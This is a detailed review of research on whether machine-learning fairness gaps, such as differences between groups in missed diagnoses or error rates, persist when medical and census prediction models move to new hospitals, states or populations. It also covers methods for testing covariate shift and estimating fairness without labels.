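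Researchers have continued to use these census tasks. Chen and colleagues, for example, used them to check their limits on fairness gaps. In *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), models learned to predict public health insurance coverage from data on 20,000 Californians and were tested on 5,000 people from each of eight states, including California. The procedure was repeated 100 times. In every state, three established fairness methods produced true positive rates for men and for women that were almost the same as a plain classifier's. The paper's own method gave more equal rates in all eight. However, the share of people with coverage was already very similar across groups, so the established methods may have had little to correct. The result is better evidence that they had little effect anywhere than that their effect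 shrank outside California.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) considers demographic shift, in which only the sizes of the groups change. If a model gives a positive prediction to 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, its overall rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. If the model meets demographic parity, its overall rate stays the same whatever the groups' sizes. The gap between the groups' rates cannot change under demographic shift, but Ding and colleagues found different gaps in different states, so a move between states probably changes more than the sizes of the groups.

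### Missed deaths in intensive care

The gap between racial groups could reverse when a model was moved from one hospital to another. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used records of intensive-care stays from 2014 and 2015 at US hospitals in one remote-care programme. They trained logistic regression models to predict death in hospital from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. The models used 14 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and urine output, but not race.

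Singh and colleagues took the ten hospitals with the most stays, trained a model on a sample of 1,631 stays from each, and tested it at the others. They repeated this with 100 random samples. They measured fairness by the false negative rate, the share of deaths that the model missed by classing the patient as low-risk. They compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with everyone else. The median gap was about 9 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 4.6 to 16.8 points. The model missed a larger share of deaths among minority patients for some pairs of hospitals and among the majority for others.

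They also measured how well the models ranked patients by risk, using AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.80, and the middle half of results fell between 0.78 and 0.83. The racial gap was not reliably smaller at hospitals where the models ranked patients well. A hospital that checked only AUROC and calibration before adopting such a model could therefore have missed a large gap.

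Some of the variation is noise. One hospital had only 74 minority patients. In the middle half of hospitals, between 3.9 and 9.3 per cent of patients died. At those rates, three to seven of the 74 would have died, and a single missed death would move the group's false negative rate by 14 to 33 points. The figures of 4.6 to 16.8 points also average the gaps without regard to which group did worse, so noise would make them positive even if the true gap were zero.

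Singh and colleagues also changed the decision threshold between hospitals. They set it at each test hospital to that hospital's own death rate, which they assumed the hospital would know in advance. Changing the threshold changes the false negative rate even if the patients and their scores are the same, so the thresholds could account for some of the change in the gaps.

Singh and colleagues then pooled the hospitals into four regions and used 5,000 stays from each. The models now ranked patients about as well in a new region as in their own, with a median change in AUROC of −0.001. The median racial gap in missed deaths was 4 percentage points, less than half the gap when models moved between single hospitals. Singh and colleagues stress that a gap remained. For example, when they moved a model from the Midwest to the West, the share of deaths it missed was 6.4 points higher among minority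 patients, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −7.7 to 17.4. The gap could be smaller because larger samples reduce noise or because pooling averages out the peculiarities of individual hospitals.

### Whether the fairest model stays the fairest

A developer often has many candidate models and can choose the one with the smallest fairness gap. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether a model chosen this way still has a small gap at other hospitals. They trained 3,456 neural networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston. The four tasks were detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no abnormality. For each task they measured gaps by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. They trained 216 networks for each of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, using ordinary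 training and five methods meant to make a model fairer or more robust.

The fairness measure was the gap between patient groups in the rate of errors that leave a sick patient undiagnosed. For the three diseases this error is a false negative, and for "no finding" it is a false positive, because the model has labeled a sick patient healthy. On the Boston data, ordinary training produced gaps as large as 30 percentage points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Some of the other methods closed such gaps with little loss of AUROC.

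Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere too, but those with smaller fairness gaps in Boston did not always have smaller gaps elsewhere. The correlation between a network's gap in Boston and its gap in the new data was 0.98 for gaps between age groups in detecting fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for gaps between groups defined by both sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung. Of the 16 pairs of diagnosis and demographic attribute, three had a positive correlation below 0.5 and five had a negative one. For those five, a developer who picked the network with the smallest gap in Boston would have tended to pick one with a larger gap elsewhere.

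The order can reverse when a correction fits only one population. The lender's correction, for example, closed group B's gap in one region and so opened a gap in another. Yang and colleagues did not establish that this caused the reversals they observed.

They examined one case in detail by moving a "no finding" network from the California data to the Boston data. In California, the gap in false positives between women and men was −0.1 points. In Boston it was 3.2 points, with more sick women wrongly called healthy. To see where the gap came from, they used the identity

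new gap = old gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

After the move, the network's false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. We can't tell from these figures what differed about the women in Boston, their X-rays or their labels.

Correlations across networks also don't show how large the gaps were, and a correlation can be weak just because the networks' gaps were all similar. As in the intensive-care study, the decision rule changed with the data, because Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset.

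They also compared ways to choose a network when a developer has data from only one place. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute, choosing the network with the smallest gap in the developer's own data worked worse than choosing the one whose internal features revealed least about a patient's group. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) attached different classifiers to RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on a large number of chest X-rays, and tested them on the Boston data. The network's early layers encoded race most weakly but gave the largest gaps between groups. This result weakens the case for treating weak encoding of race as a sign of fairness, but the study used only one hospital's data, so it did not test whether choosing a network this way works for a move to another hospital.

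### Newer image models with one threshold

Yang and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a network design from 2017. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, studied more recent designs and kept the threshold fixed. They took nine publicly available image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on top of each for 13 chest X-ray findings. That gave 117 models, each with a single threshold for every group and every hospital. They counted a gap as significant if it was larger than chance would plausibly produce:

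| Dataset | Models tested | Models with a significant sex gap in false positives | Models with a significant race gap in false positives | Median race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 117 | 93 | 107 | 12 points |
| CheXpert (California) | 117 | 55 | 54 | 6 points |
| PadChest (Spain) | 54 | 46 | Race not recorded | |
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 90 | 36 | Race not recorded | |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 (Maryland) | 54 | 0 | Race not recorded | |

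None of these models showed a sex gap in false positives when tested in Maryland, but most did when tested in Spain. Sample size affects these counts, because a small gap is harder to detect among fewer patients, but it does not seem to fully explain the difference. The Vietnamese test set had 3,000 images, and the Maryland one had 25,596 images from 2,797 patients.

The race gaps are less comparable than they look, because the Boston data had four racial groups and the Californian data had three, with no Hispanic test patients. Lotfinia and colleagues define the gap as the highest group rate minus the lowest, which tends to be larger when there are more groups. They would expect a gap of 3.8 points by chance in Boston and 2.9 in California, so the number of groups explains only part of the difference between 12 and 6. The missing group also affects which group had the fewest false positives.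 In Boston this was the Hispanic group for 89 of the 117 models, and in California it was the Black group for 68.

None of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUROC at either hospital. The models seem to have ranked patients about equally well within each group, but the groups' scores were at different levels relative to the shared threshold. The group with the lowest false positive rate therefore often had the lowest true positive rate too. A model with equal AUROC in every group can still have unequal error rates, and the size of the inequality can vary by hospital. The test could have missed real gaps in AUROC, however. In Boston the median race gap was 0.060, and the test would typically detect only gaps of about 0.082 or more.

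This study gives the cleanest comparison of one decision rule in several hospitals, but its classifiers were trained on images pooled across the datasets, so none of the hospitals was new. The gaps might differ more at a hospital that contributed no training data.

Some performance differences between patient groups recur across populations. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) evaluates six models on three X-ray datasets. The models, which learned by matching images to text, performed differently across age groups but more equally by sex and race. Lotfinia and colleagues likewise found that, within hospitals, 116 of their 117 models had a significant age gap in false positives. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* (2026) describes a model that detects weak pumping of the heart in chest scans. At a second institution, its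 AUROC was 0.76 and it did best for men and for people over 65, much as it had at the first. Age changes how a chest looks in every country, which may be why age differences carry over to new populations more than others do.

### A gap that appeared among veterans

Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, moved a model from Stanford to a quite different population. The model predicts prolonged opioid use after surgery, defined as at least one new opioid prescription between 90 and 180 days afterwards. They tested it on 8,301 Stanford patients and then on 397,150 Veterans Health Administration patients. The outcome was more common among the veterans (34.3 per cent against 14.7 per cent), and the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70.

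At Stanford, Naderalvojoud and colleagues found no differences in AUROC between subgroups. Among the veterans they found several:

| Veterans compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hispanic, not Hispanic | 0.68, 0.70 |
| Prior opioid prescription, none | 0.63, 0.68 |
| Depression, no depression | 0.68, 0.69 |
| Severe other illness, mild other illness | 0.69, 0.71 |

Most of these gaps are small and may have existed at Stanford too, even though the study found equal performance there. Naderalvojoud and colleagues counted two subgroups as different when their 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. There were nearly fifty times as many veterans as Stanford patients, which made the veterans' intervals much narrower, so a difference of 0.02 could be detectable among veterans but not at Stanford.

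The gap between patients with and without a prior opioid prescription is larger, and the move does not fully explain it. When Naderalvojoud and colleagues retrained the model on veterans, the AUROC rose to 0.82, but this gap persisted. Prescriptions may be harder to predict for people who already take opioids. The choice of algorithm also affected the gaps, so the gaps that appear after a move do not reflect the new population alone. With XGBoost, a decision-tree method, the gaps among veterans by gender and obesity were larger than with the original logistic regression, and the gaps by depression and ethnicity were smaller.

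Naderalvojoud and colleagues attribute the changes largely to the higher outcome rate, and they list as a limitation that they did not consider covariate shift. Covariate shift could itself have raised the outcome rate, because the veterans may include more people at high risk. Among veterans with a prior prescription, the model underestimated the risk at scores below 0.6. This hints that something else changed too, because a score that equalled the true probability would have stayed correct under covariate shift. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model that leaves out relevant information can also become miscalibrated when the mix of patients changes, as the lender's cheap credit report did.

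### Gaps that come from pooling places

Researchers who have data from several hospitals often combine it into one test set. This makes the groups larger and the estimates less noisy, but it can make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between groups.

Suppose the lender works in two regions. In the first, both groups have the old mix of records and the lender approves 60 per cent of each. In the second, both have the worse mix and it approves 50 per cent of each. If 80 per cent of group A's applicants live in the first region and 80 per cent of group B's live in the second, the pooled approval rates are 58 and 52 per cent. An auditor who sees only the pooled rates would find a gap of 6 points, although there is no gap in either region. The lender might still want to know about the pooled gap, since group B is approved less often overall, but treating group B differently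 within a region would create an inequality there.

Lotfinia and colleagues saw the same effect in their X-ray models. When patients from both hospitals were pooled, the median race gap in false positives was 21 points, compared with 12 and 6 within the two hospitals. Forty models had a significant race gap in AUROC in the pooled data, but none did within either hospital. Among pooled patients without a collapsed lung, one model wrongly reported one in 34 per cent of X-rays from Asian patients and 11 per cent from Hispanic patients. But 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian test patients came from the Californian hospital, and all the Hispanic patients came from the Boston hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that fairness evaluations usually report each hospital separately.

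Tests can also exaggerate the evidence for a gap by treating multiple X-rays of the same patient as independent. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance. A test that counted images still found a "significant" gap in false positives 52 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. When they resampled whole patients, the rate was 5.2 per cent. An auditor who counts images could easily conclude that a gap had appeared at a new hospital when only the sample had changed.

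Pooling patients from different hospitals can also hide a change in fairness. *From prediction to practice* (Watson, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) describes models that predict liver and kidney problems during chemotherapy, built with data from three UK hospitals. It reports low unfairness on an index that compares how much different groups of patients benefit from the predictions. But the paper calculates the index over all the unseen patients together, and 1,563 of the 1,707 patients in the two datasets kept out of training came from one hospital. Even if a model had treated groups quite differently at the smaller hospital, its 144 patients would hardly have affected the result.

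### How much of the change was covariate shift

Two of the hospital studies checked whether the inputs had changed, and both found that they had. Singh and colleagues found that the distribution of patients' measurements differed significantly between every pair of hospitals, but the size of the difference was only weakly correlated with the loss in a model's AUROC or calibration. This fits the lender's example, in which the effect depends on where the inputs change as well as how much. Many applicants can move from middle to high records without affecting the selection rate, while a smaller movement across the approval threshold changes it.

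Singh and colleagues also used an algorithm that infers possible causal links from data. It indicated that race directly affected nine of the 14 inputs and that four of those nine also varied by hospital. They conclude that relationships between inputs and death learned at one hospital will not suit another, but differences in the inputs alone do not show this. If the mix of inputs within each racial group differs between hospitals, the gap in missed deaths can differ too, even when patients with the same inputs are equally likely to die at either hospital.

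Yang and colleagues compared four distributions between datasets: the images, the images within each group, the frequency of each disease, and its frequency within each group. All four differed significantly. Covariate shift alone usually changes all four, and so does label shift, so these differences don't show which kinds of shift occurred. To distinguish them, Yang and colleagues would have had to compare the chance of disease for similar images at different hospitals.

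There are other reasons to think these shifts were compound. Forty per cent of the Boston X-rays carry the label "no finding", compared with 10 per cent of the Californian ones. The patients' health probably does not differ that much, so the hospitals may also differ in whom they X-ray or in how doctors' reports are turned into labels. Schrouff and colleagues, who studied dermatology and intensive care, likewise found that several things changed at once.

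Yang and colleagues also rebalanced a test set so that every combination of age and race had the same share of patients and the same disease rate. Some gaps shrank, including the race gap for "no finding" and the age gap for an enlarged heart, but significant gaps remained. Differences in disease rates therefore explain some of the gaps but not others.

A researcher could estimate how much of a change in a fairness gap comes from the inputs by holding the threshold fixed, reweighting the patients at one hospital until their inputs matched those at the other, and measuring how much of the change remained. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues did this. It would be feasible with 14 clinical measurements but much harder with X-rays, because neural networks can often tell which hospital an image came from, and images from two hospitals may then have too little in common to reweight.

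## Does the covariate shift assumption hold in real data, and can it be checked?

The covariate shift assumption is that P(X) has changed and P(Y|X) has not. An auditor can check P(X) using only the new people's inputs, but checking P(Y|X) also requires their labels. In economic data, researchers who had labels have usually found that P(Y|X) changed too. The evidence from hospitals is less clear.

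### What inputs without labels can show

A lender that sorts applicants into three kinds of record can compare two populations by counting the applicants of each kind. With dozens of inputs, researchers usually train a classifier to predict which population each person came from. If the two input distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than chance. Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, trained such classifiers on pairs of US hospitals, using 306 features of each intensive-care patient. The average AUROC was 0.94, so the classifiers could usually distinguish patients from the two hospitals.

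A difference in inputs, however large, cannot refute covariate shift. Any new input distribution that satisfies overlap can be combined with the old chance of the label at each input. The product, P_dep(x) × P_eval(y|x), is a valid joint distribution that satisfies covariate shift and has exactly the inputs the auditor observed. Those inputs are also consistent with any other label probabilities. If 40 per cent of group B's new applicants have middle records, the lender sees the same files whether half of them will repay or none will. The records would not have revealed the concept drift in the earlier example either, because only the chance of repaying changed.

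Label shift is easier to refute, because it limits which input distributions are possible. If the records of would-be repayers and would-be defaulters have not changed, the new population must be a mixture of the two, with some base rate p:

share with low records = 0.16p + 0.64(1 − p)

share with middle records = 0.20p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20

share with high records = 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

The middle share is 0.20 whatever p is. If the lender finds that 0.40 of group B's applicants have middle records, label shift within the group cannot explain this. Sampling error would not explain it either, because in a sample of 1,000 applicants the share would rarely differ from 0.20 by more than 0.03.

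Ruling out label shift doesn't establish covariate shift, because P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can both change. An observed middle share of 0.20 would not establish label shift either, because shares of 0.46, 0.20 and 0.34 fit both label shift with a base rate of 0.38 and covariate shift with a base rate of 0.47. Schrouff and colleagues point out that many methods for detecting either kind of shift assume that nothing else has changed.

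### A test that uses some labels

Once the new loans have ended, the lender can compare the repayment rate at each record with the old rate, but only for middle and high records, because it refuses everyone with a low one. Suppose the rate among group B's middle-record borrowers has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38. If its old figure is precise, the lender needs about 130 such borrowers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. It would need about 780 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 0.45.

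With dozens of inputs, hardly any two people are alike, so the auditor has to compare whole datasets after making their inputs match. Pfohl and colleagues did this for two groups in their controlled evaluation. Schrouff and colleagues designed a test that does it for two places:

1. The researchers draw a causal graph of the group, the inputs and the label. For each variable, they want to know whether its distribution, given its causes, differs between the two places.
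2. They split the data from each place into one part for estimating weights and another for the comparison.
3. They train a classifier to tell the places apart using only the variable's causes. From its output they compute weights that give the causes the same distribution in both places.
4. They compare the weighted average of the variable in the two places with a t-test, repeat this on 100 random resamples, and combine the results into one p-value.

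A variable with no recorded causes needs no weights. An image has too many dimensions to compare directly, so the comparison uses the output of a model that predicts the diagnosis from the image.

For the lender, the variable is repayment and its cause is the applicant's record. Group B's base rate fell from 0.50 to 0.38 under covariate shift. Schrouff and colleagues aim to weight the data so that every combination of causes is equally common, so each of the three kinds of record counts for a third. Weighted repayment is then (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.50 in both populations, and the test finds no change in P(Y|X). If people with each record had become 12 points less likely to repay, the weighted average would be 0.50 before the shift and 0.38 after it.

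Because the test compares averages, it can miss changes that cancel out. If repayment rose from 0.2 to 0.3 for low records and fell from 0.8 to 0.7 for high ones, the weighted average would still be 0.50, but with the old mix of records the lender's true positive rate would drop from 0.84 to 0.76.

Schrouff and colleagues checked the test on skin-condition data. When they compared the data with itself, the test found false differences in 2 to 8.5 per cent of tests, against an intended 5 per cent, and the rate varied more when samples were small. When they removed some young acne patients, it correctly found changes in age and in the labels but none in the images. When they shuffled the diagnoses at random, it found changes in 19 of the 27 labels and none in the images given the label, which they count as a success. But the test should arguably have found a change in the images given the label,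 because after shuffling, the images labelled as eczema, for example, were no longer mostly of eczema.

### A skin-condition model outside the United States

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on about 12,000 cases from a US teledermatology service, in which patients send photographs to be diagnosed remotely. The model chooses among 26 skin conditions and an "other" category. They counted it as correct if the true condition was among its top three guesses, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia and on 21,661 from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand:

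| Age | US accuracy | Colombian accuracy | Australian and New Zealand accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 points in the US, 12.86 in Colombia and 21.3 in Australia and New Zealand. An audit on the US data would have found the model fair by age.

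For Colombia, the test found that all three parts of the data had shifted. The median patient age was 44, compared with 40 in the US. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 labels differed in frequency. The images also differed between the two countries for patients of the same age, sex and diagnosis. For example, older women with one common benign growth had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the US. Differences in how common each condition was do not fully explain the gaps in accuracy between age groups, because accuracy on that growth rose with age in Colombia but not in the US.

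These results show a compound shift in Schrouff and colleagues' causal sense. Like Yang and colleagues' comparisons of X-ray datasets, they don't refute covariate shift as usually defined, because they don't show how often patients with similar images had each condition. Schrouff and colleagues' causal account still makes covariate shift unlikely, because if the disease causes the image, P(Y|X) stays fixed only when changes in disease frequency and photography happen to offset each other exactly.

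### An intensive-care model in cardiac units

In their other case, Schrouff and colleagues used a single Boston hospital. They trained a model on 17,641 patients in general intensive-care units to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in two cardiac units. The gap in accuracy between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7. The gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but the model did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units.

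The cardiac patients were older and more often male, had different past illnesses and got different treatments. The test did not reject the hypothesis that patients with the same demographics, past illnesses and treatments were equally likely to have a long stay in either type of unit (p = 0.18). Schrouff and colleagues doubt that this result supports a stable P(Y|X). The classifier that supplied the weights used 5,873 treatment features and identified the type of unit 87 per cent of the time. The two groups of patients therefore differed so much that a few cases could dominate the comparison, and the test may have had little power. The records also lacked the reason for each patient's admission, which Schrouff and colleagues consider a main influence on everything else in the data.

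They also showed why it matters to know the kind of shift before correcting a model. They adjusted the model's predictions to equalise odds across age groups in the general units, and the age gap in accuracy there fell from 7 points to 0.8. But in the cardiac units, the adjusted model's gap was 11.4 points, larger than before the correction.

### Prediction sets in new hospitals

Tuwani and Beam tested the assumption indirectly, using the same multi-hospital intensive-care records as Singh and colleagues. Their method gives each patient a prediction set, a list of possible outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, here 90 per cent. They score how poorly the model fits the true outcome of each patient in a labelled sample, then find the cut-off that 90 per cent of the scores fall at or below. A new patient's set contains every possible outcome whose score is also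 at or below the cut-off. This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the sets contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time on average if the new patients come from the same distribution as the labelled sample.

If the inputs have shifted, coverage can fall below 90 per cent. Giving each labelled patient an importance weight restores the guarantee, provided that P(Y|X) is the same and the weights are right. Tuwani and Beam had the new hospital's outcomes too, so they could measure whether reweighting worked:

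| Prediction | Tests below 90% coverage, unweighted | Tests below 90% coverage, weighted | Average size of set, unweighted | Average size of set, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death (2 outcomes) | 63% | 5% | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Diagnostic categories (8 outcomes) | 78% | 27% | 4.85 | 6.81 |
| Days left in intensive care | 60% | 10% | 7.9 | 34.0 |

They conclude that covariate shift is the main difference between these hospitals, but the larger sets weaken that conclusion, because a set that contains every outcome is always right. If no set was empty, an average size of 1.64 means that 64 per cent of patients got a set containing both death and survival. The model then needed to be right for only 72 per cent of the other patients to reach 90 per cent coverage, which it might do even if P(Y|X) had changed. Similarly, an interval 34 days wide easily covers the true length of stay when most patients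 stay two or three days. The hospitals' patients were also nearly separable, which tends to produce extreme weights and very large sets.

Coverage was uneven across ethnic groups. Without weights, the prediction sets reached 90 per cent coverage for one of six groups when predicting death and for none on the other two tasks. With weights, they reached it for five groups when predicting death, four when predicting diagnostic categories and none when predicting length of stay. Tuwani and Beam estimated the weights for each hospital as a whole, so the coverage guarantee did not apply to each group separately. Coverage might therefore fall short for a group even if P(Y|X) were stable.

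### How often P(Y|X) changes in tabular data

The most direct evidence comes from data in tables, such as census records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models in one place or period, tested them in another and divided each loss of accuracy into a part due to P(X) and a part due to P(Y|X). They compared P(Y|X) on a shared input distribution, in which an input is common only if it is common in both populations:

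shared share of x ∝ P_eval(x) × P_dep(x) / (P_eval(x) + P_dep(x))

For example, suppose group B's shares of low, middle and high records change from 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and repayment at middle records also falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The lender's accuracy drops from 0.74 to 0.64. On the shared distribution, where the shares are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18, its accuracy is 0.71 with the old repayment rates and 0.68 with the new ones. So the change in P(Y|X) accounts for about 3 of the 10 points, and the change in records accounts for the other 7.

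Liu and colleagues used three prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, as well as taxi journeys and traffic accidents. Their chosen examples were:

| Prediction | Move | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Long taxi ride | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
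| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | California, younger to older | 11.2 | 0% |

The last of these is artificial. They created it by sampling different ages, because they found no natural move between places in which the change in P(X) dominated. Among moves that reduced accuracy by more than 8 points, the change in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87 per cent of cases, though the paper's introduction gives 80 per cent. It is unclear how many moves these percentages describe, because the paper gives 169 both as that number and as the number of all the moves it considered.

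These figures cover only shifts that greatly reduced accuracy, in data from economics and transport, so they do not establish that P(Y|X) changes in 87 per cent of all real shifts. They also concern accuracy rather than fairness, and a fixed model's demographic parity gap does not depend on P(Y|X).

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, extended the census experiments to all 7,650 moves between states on the three tasks. They used a language model to convert each person's record into a list of numbers, trained a small network on the lists from one state, and adjusted it with 32 labelled people from another. On the insurance task, the adjustment raised performance by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst moves. The gains were larger where P(Y|X) had changed more, so serious changes may be concentrated in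 a minority of moves. Thirty-two people are far too few to measure a fairness gap, because if half were in each group and half of each group had the positive label, each true positive rate would rest on eight people.

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) state that almost all real shifts are unknown mixtures of changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X). They assembled 15 tasks from finance, education, policy and medicine, choosing only those where accuracy fell significantly on the shifted data. A model's original accuracy and the change in label frequency together explained 99 per cent of the variation in its accuracy on the shifted data. Changes in P(X) or P(Y|X) can also change label frequency, so this result doesn't show that label shift was responsible.

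P(Y|X) seems steadier between demographic groups than between places. Liu and colleagues took five datasets common in fairness research, trained a model on the largest group defined by sex and race, and tested it on the smallest. Its error rate there was only slightly higher than that of the best model for the smaller group. But this comparison uses only yes-or-no predictions, so it can miss differences in P(Y|X). If low-record applicants repaid at a rate of 0.2 in one group and 0.4 in the other, the most accurate prediction would be "default" for both. This may be why Pfohl and colleagues found that adding race improved predictions of public insurance, even though that is one of the five tasks Liu and colleagues tested.

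### Why the assumption fails

The main suspect is an unrecorded variable. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, analyse a hidden variable U that influences both the inputs and the label. The two distributions are then averages over U:

P(x) = Σ P(u) × P(x|u)

P(Y = 1|x) = Σ P(u|x) × P(Y = 1|x, u), each summed over the values u

If U becomes more or less common, both averages can change, even though nothing has changed for people with a given x and u.

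Suppose the lender does not record whether applicants have secure jobs. Applicants with secure jobs have better records, and they are also more likely to repay than others with the same record:

| Job | Low, middle, high records | Chance of repaying at each |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.35, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Insecure | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.50 |

If half the applicants have secure jobs, these figures give the lender's original evaluation population, with record shares of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40 and repayment rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If only a fifth of group B's applicants in a new region have secure jobs, the shares become 0.52, 0.20 and 0.28, the repayment rates fall to 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67, and the true base rate is 0.35.

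The lender cannot tell from the records whether covariate shift or label shift has occurred. If it assumes covariate shift, it estimates a base rate of 0.43. But the middle share is still 0.20, so the new records also fit label shift perfectly, with an estimated base rate of 0.25. An auditor who assumed covariate shift would expect 68 per cent of group B's approved borrowers to repay, when only 55 per cent will. If group A has not changed, 70 per cent of its approved borrowers will repay, so the auditor would predict a gap in positive predictive value of about 0.03 instead of the true 0.15.

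The assumption also fails if the label is defined or recorded differently across datasets. In Schrouff and colleagues' skin data, several clinicians agreed on the US labels, while biopsies confirmed some of the Australian ones. Two patients with identical photographs could therefore get different labels. The statistical test cannot distinguish this from a real difference in disease, and Schrouff and colleagues note that only detailed knowledge of the datasets can reveal it. Group membership can also be defined or recorded differently. Clinicians recorded most patients' sex in the US data, whereas patients in Colombia reported their own.

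Policies and decisions can change the label for the same inputs. Reddy and colleagues give the example of predicting who receives food stamps. US states have different eligibility rules, so families with the same income and size may qualify in one state and not in another. A model's own decisions could have a similar effect. If a hospital gives extra care to patients with high risk scores, their death rate will be lower than it was for earlier patients with the same inputs.

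Liu and colleagues expect P(Y|X) to be more stable for images and text, because the input usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. This is plausible for photographs of cats but less so for medical images, where the label may come from a biopsy or other information that is not in the picture.

### Can more inputs restore the assumption?

If P(Y|X) changes because a variable is missing from X, the lender can fix this by recording the variable. Once X includes applicants' job security, P(Y|X) is stable again, because people with the same record and the same job security are as likely to repay as before.

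Liu and colleagues tried this with the income model that lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. They trained one model on each place, found the people for whom the two disagreed most, and described them with a small decision tree. Many were college graduates in management, business and education. They guessed that language might matter in these jobs, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census data, and the loss fell to 2.1 points.

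Adding English proficiency made no significant difference when they moved the model to South Dakota, where Liu and colleagues had attributed 65 per cent of a 9.9-point loss to P(Y|X). So which input helps depends on where the model is deployed. They also needed labels from Puerto Rico to find where the models disagreed and to confirm that the new input helped. An auditor without deployment labels could guess that English proficiency would help and add it, but could not check whether it did.

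Extra inputs also make the populations look more different. Reddy and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, adding informative inputs that are neither causes nor effects of the label reduces the change in P(Y|X) but increases the change in P(X). The lender's importance weights run from 0.7 for high records to 1.3 for low ones. After it adds job security, they run from 0.4 for applicants with secure jobs to 1.6 for the rest. With hundreds of inputs, overlap may disappear, and the assumption then doesn't help predict outcomes for many of the new people. Reddy and colleagues conclude that no finite set of recorded inputs can fully remove the ambiguity that hidden variables create. Adding an effect of the label, like the reported cough in the lung cancer example, can make P(Y|X) less stable.

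Another option is to collect a few labels where P(Y|X) is most likely to have changed. When Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data, choosing them from the region where the two models disagreed improved accuracy more than choosing them at random. An auditor could use the same approach to decide whose outcomes to follow up first, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may raise privacy and ethical concerns if those people belong to marginalised groups.

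## How can fairness be estimated for a deployment population without labels?

A lender that moves into a new region sees its applicants' records at once but may wait years to learn who repays. To find out sooner whether its model treats the groups alike, it has to combine the new records with repayment outcomes from the old region. This works if covariate shift holds within each group, which the lender cannot check without outcomes from the new region. According to *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021), an auditor can estimate many popular performance measures this way even if the model is wrong.

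*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) points out that the choice of assumption affects error rates as well as base rates. If group B's new shares of low, middle and high records were 0.46, 0.20 and 0.34, both covariate shift and label shift would fit the data, but the group's true positive rate would be 0.80 under covariate shift and 0.84 under label shift.

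### What an auditor can count

Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, compute the usual group measures from a few averages. For each group, s is the share that the lender approves, p is the share that would repay, and j is the share that is approved and would repay. The true positive rate is then j / p, the false positive rate is (s − j) / (1 − p), and the positive predictive value is j / s.

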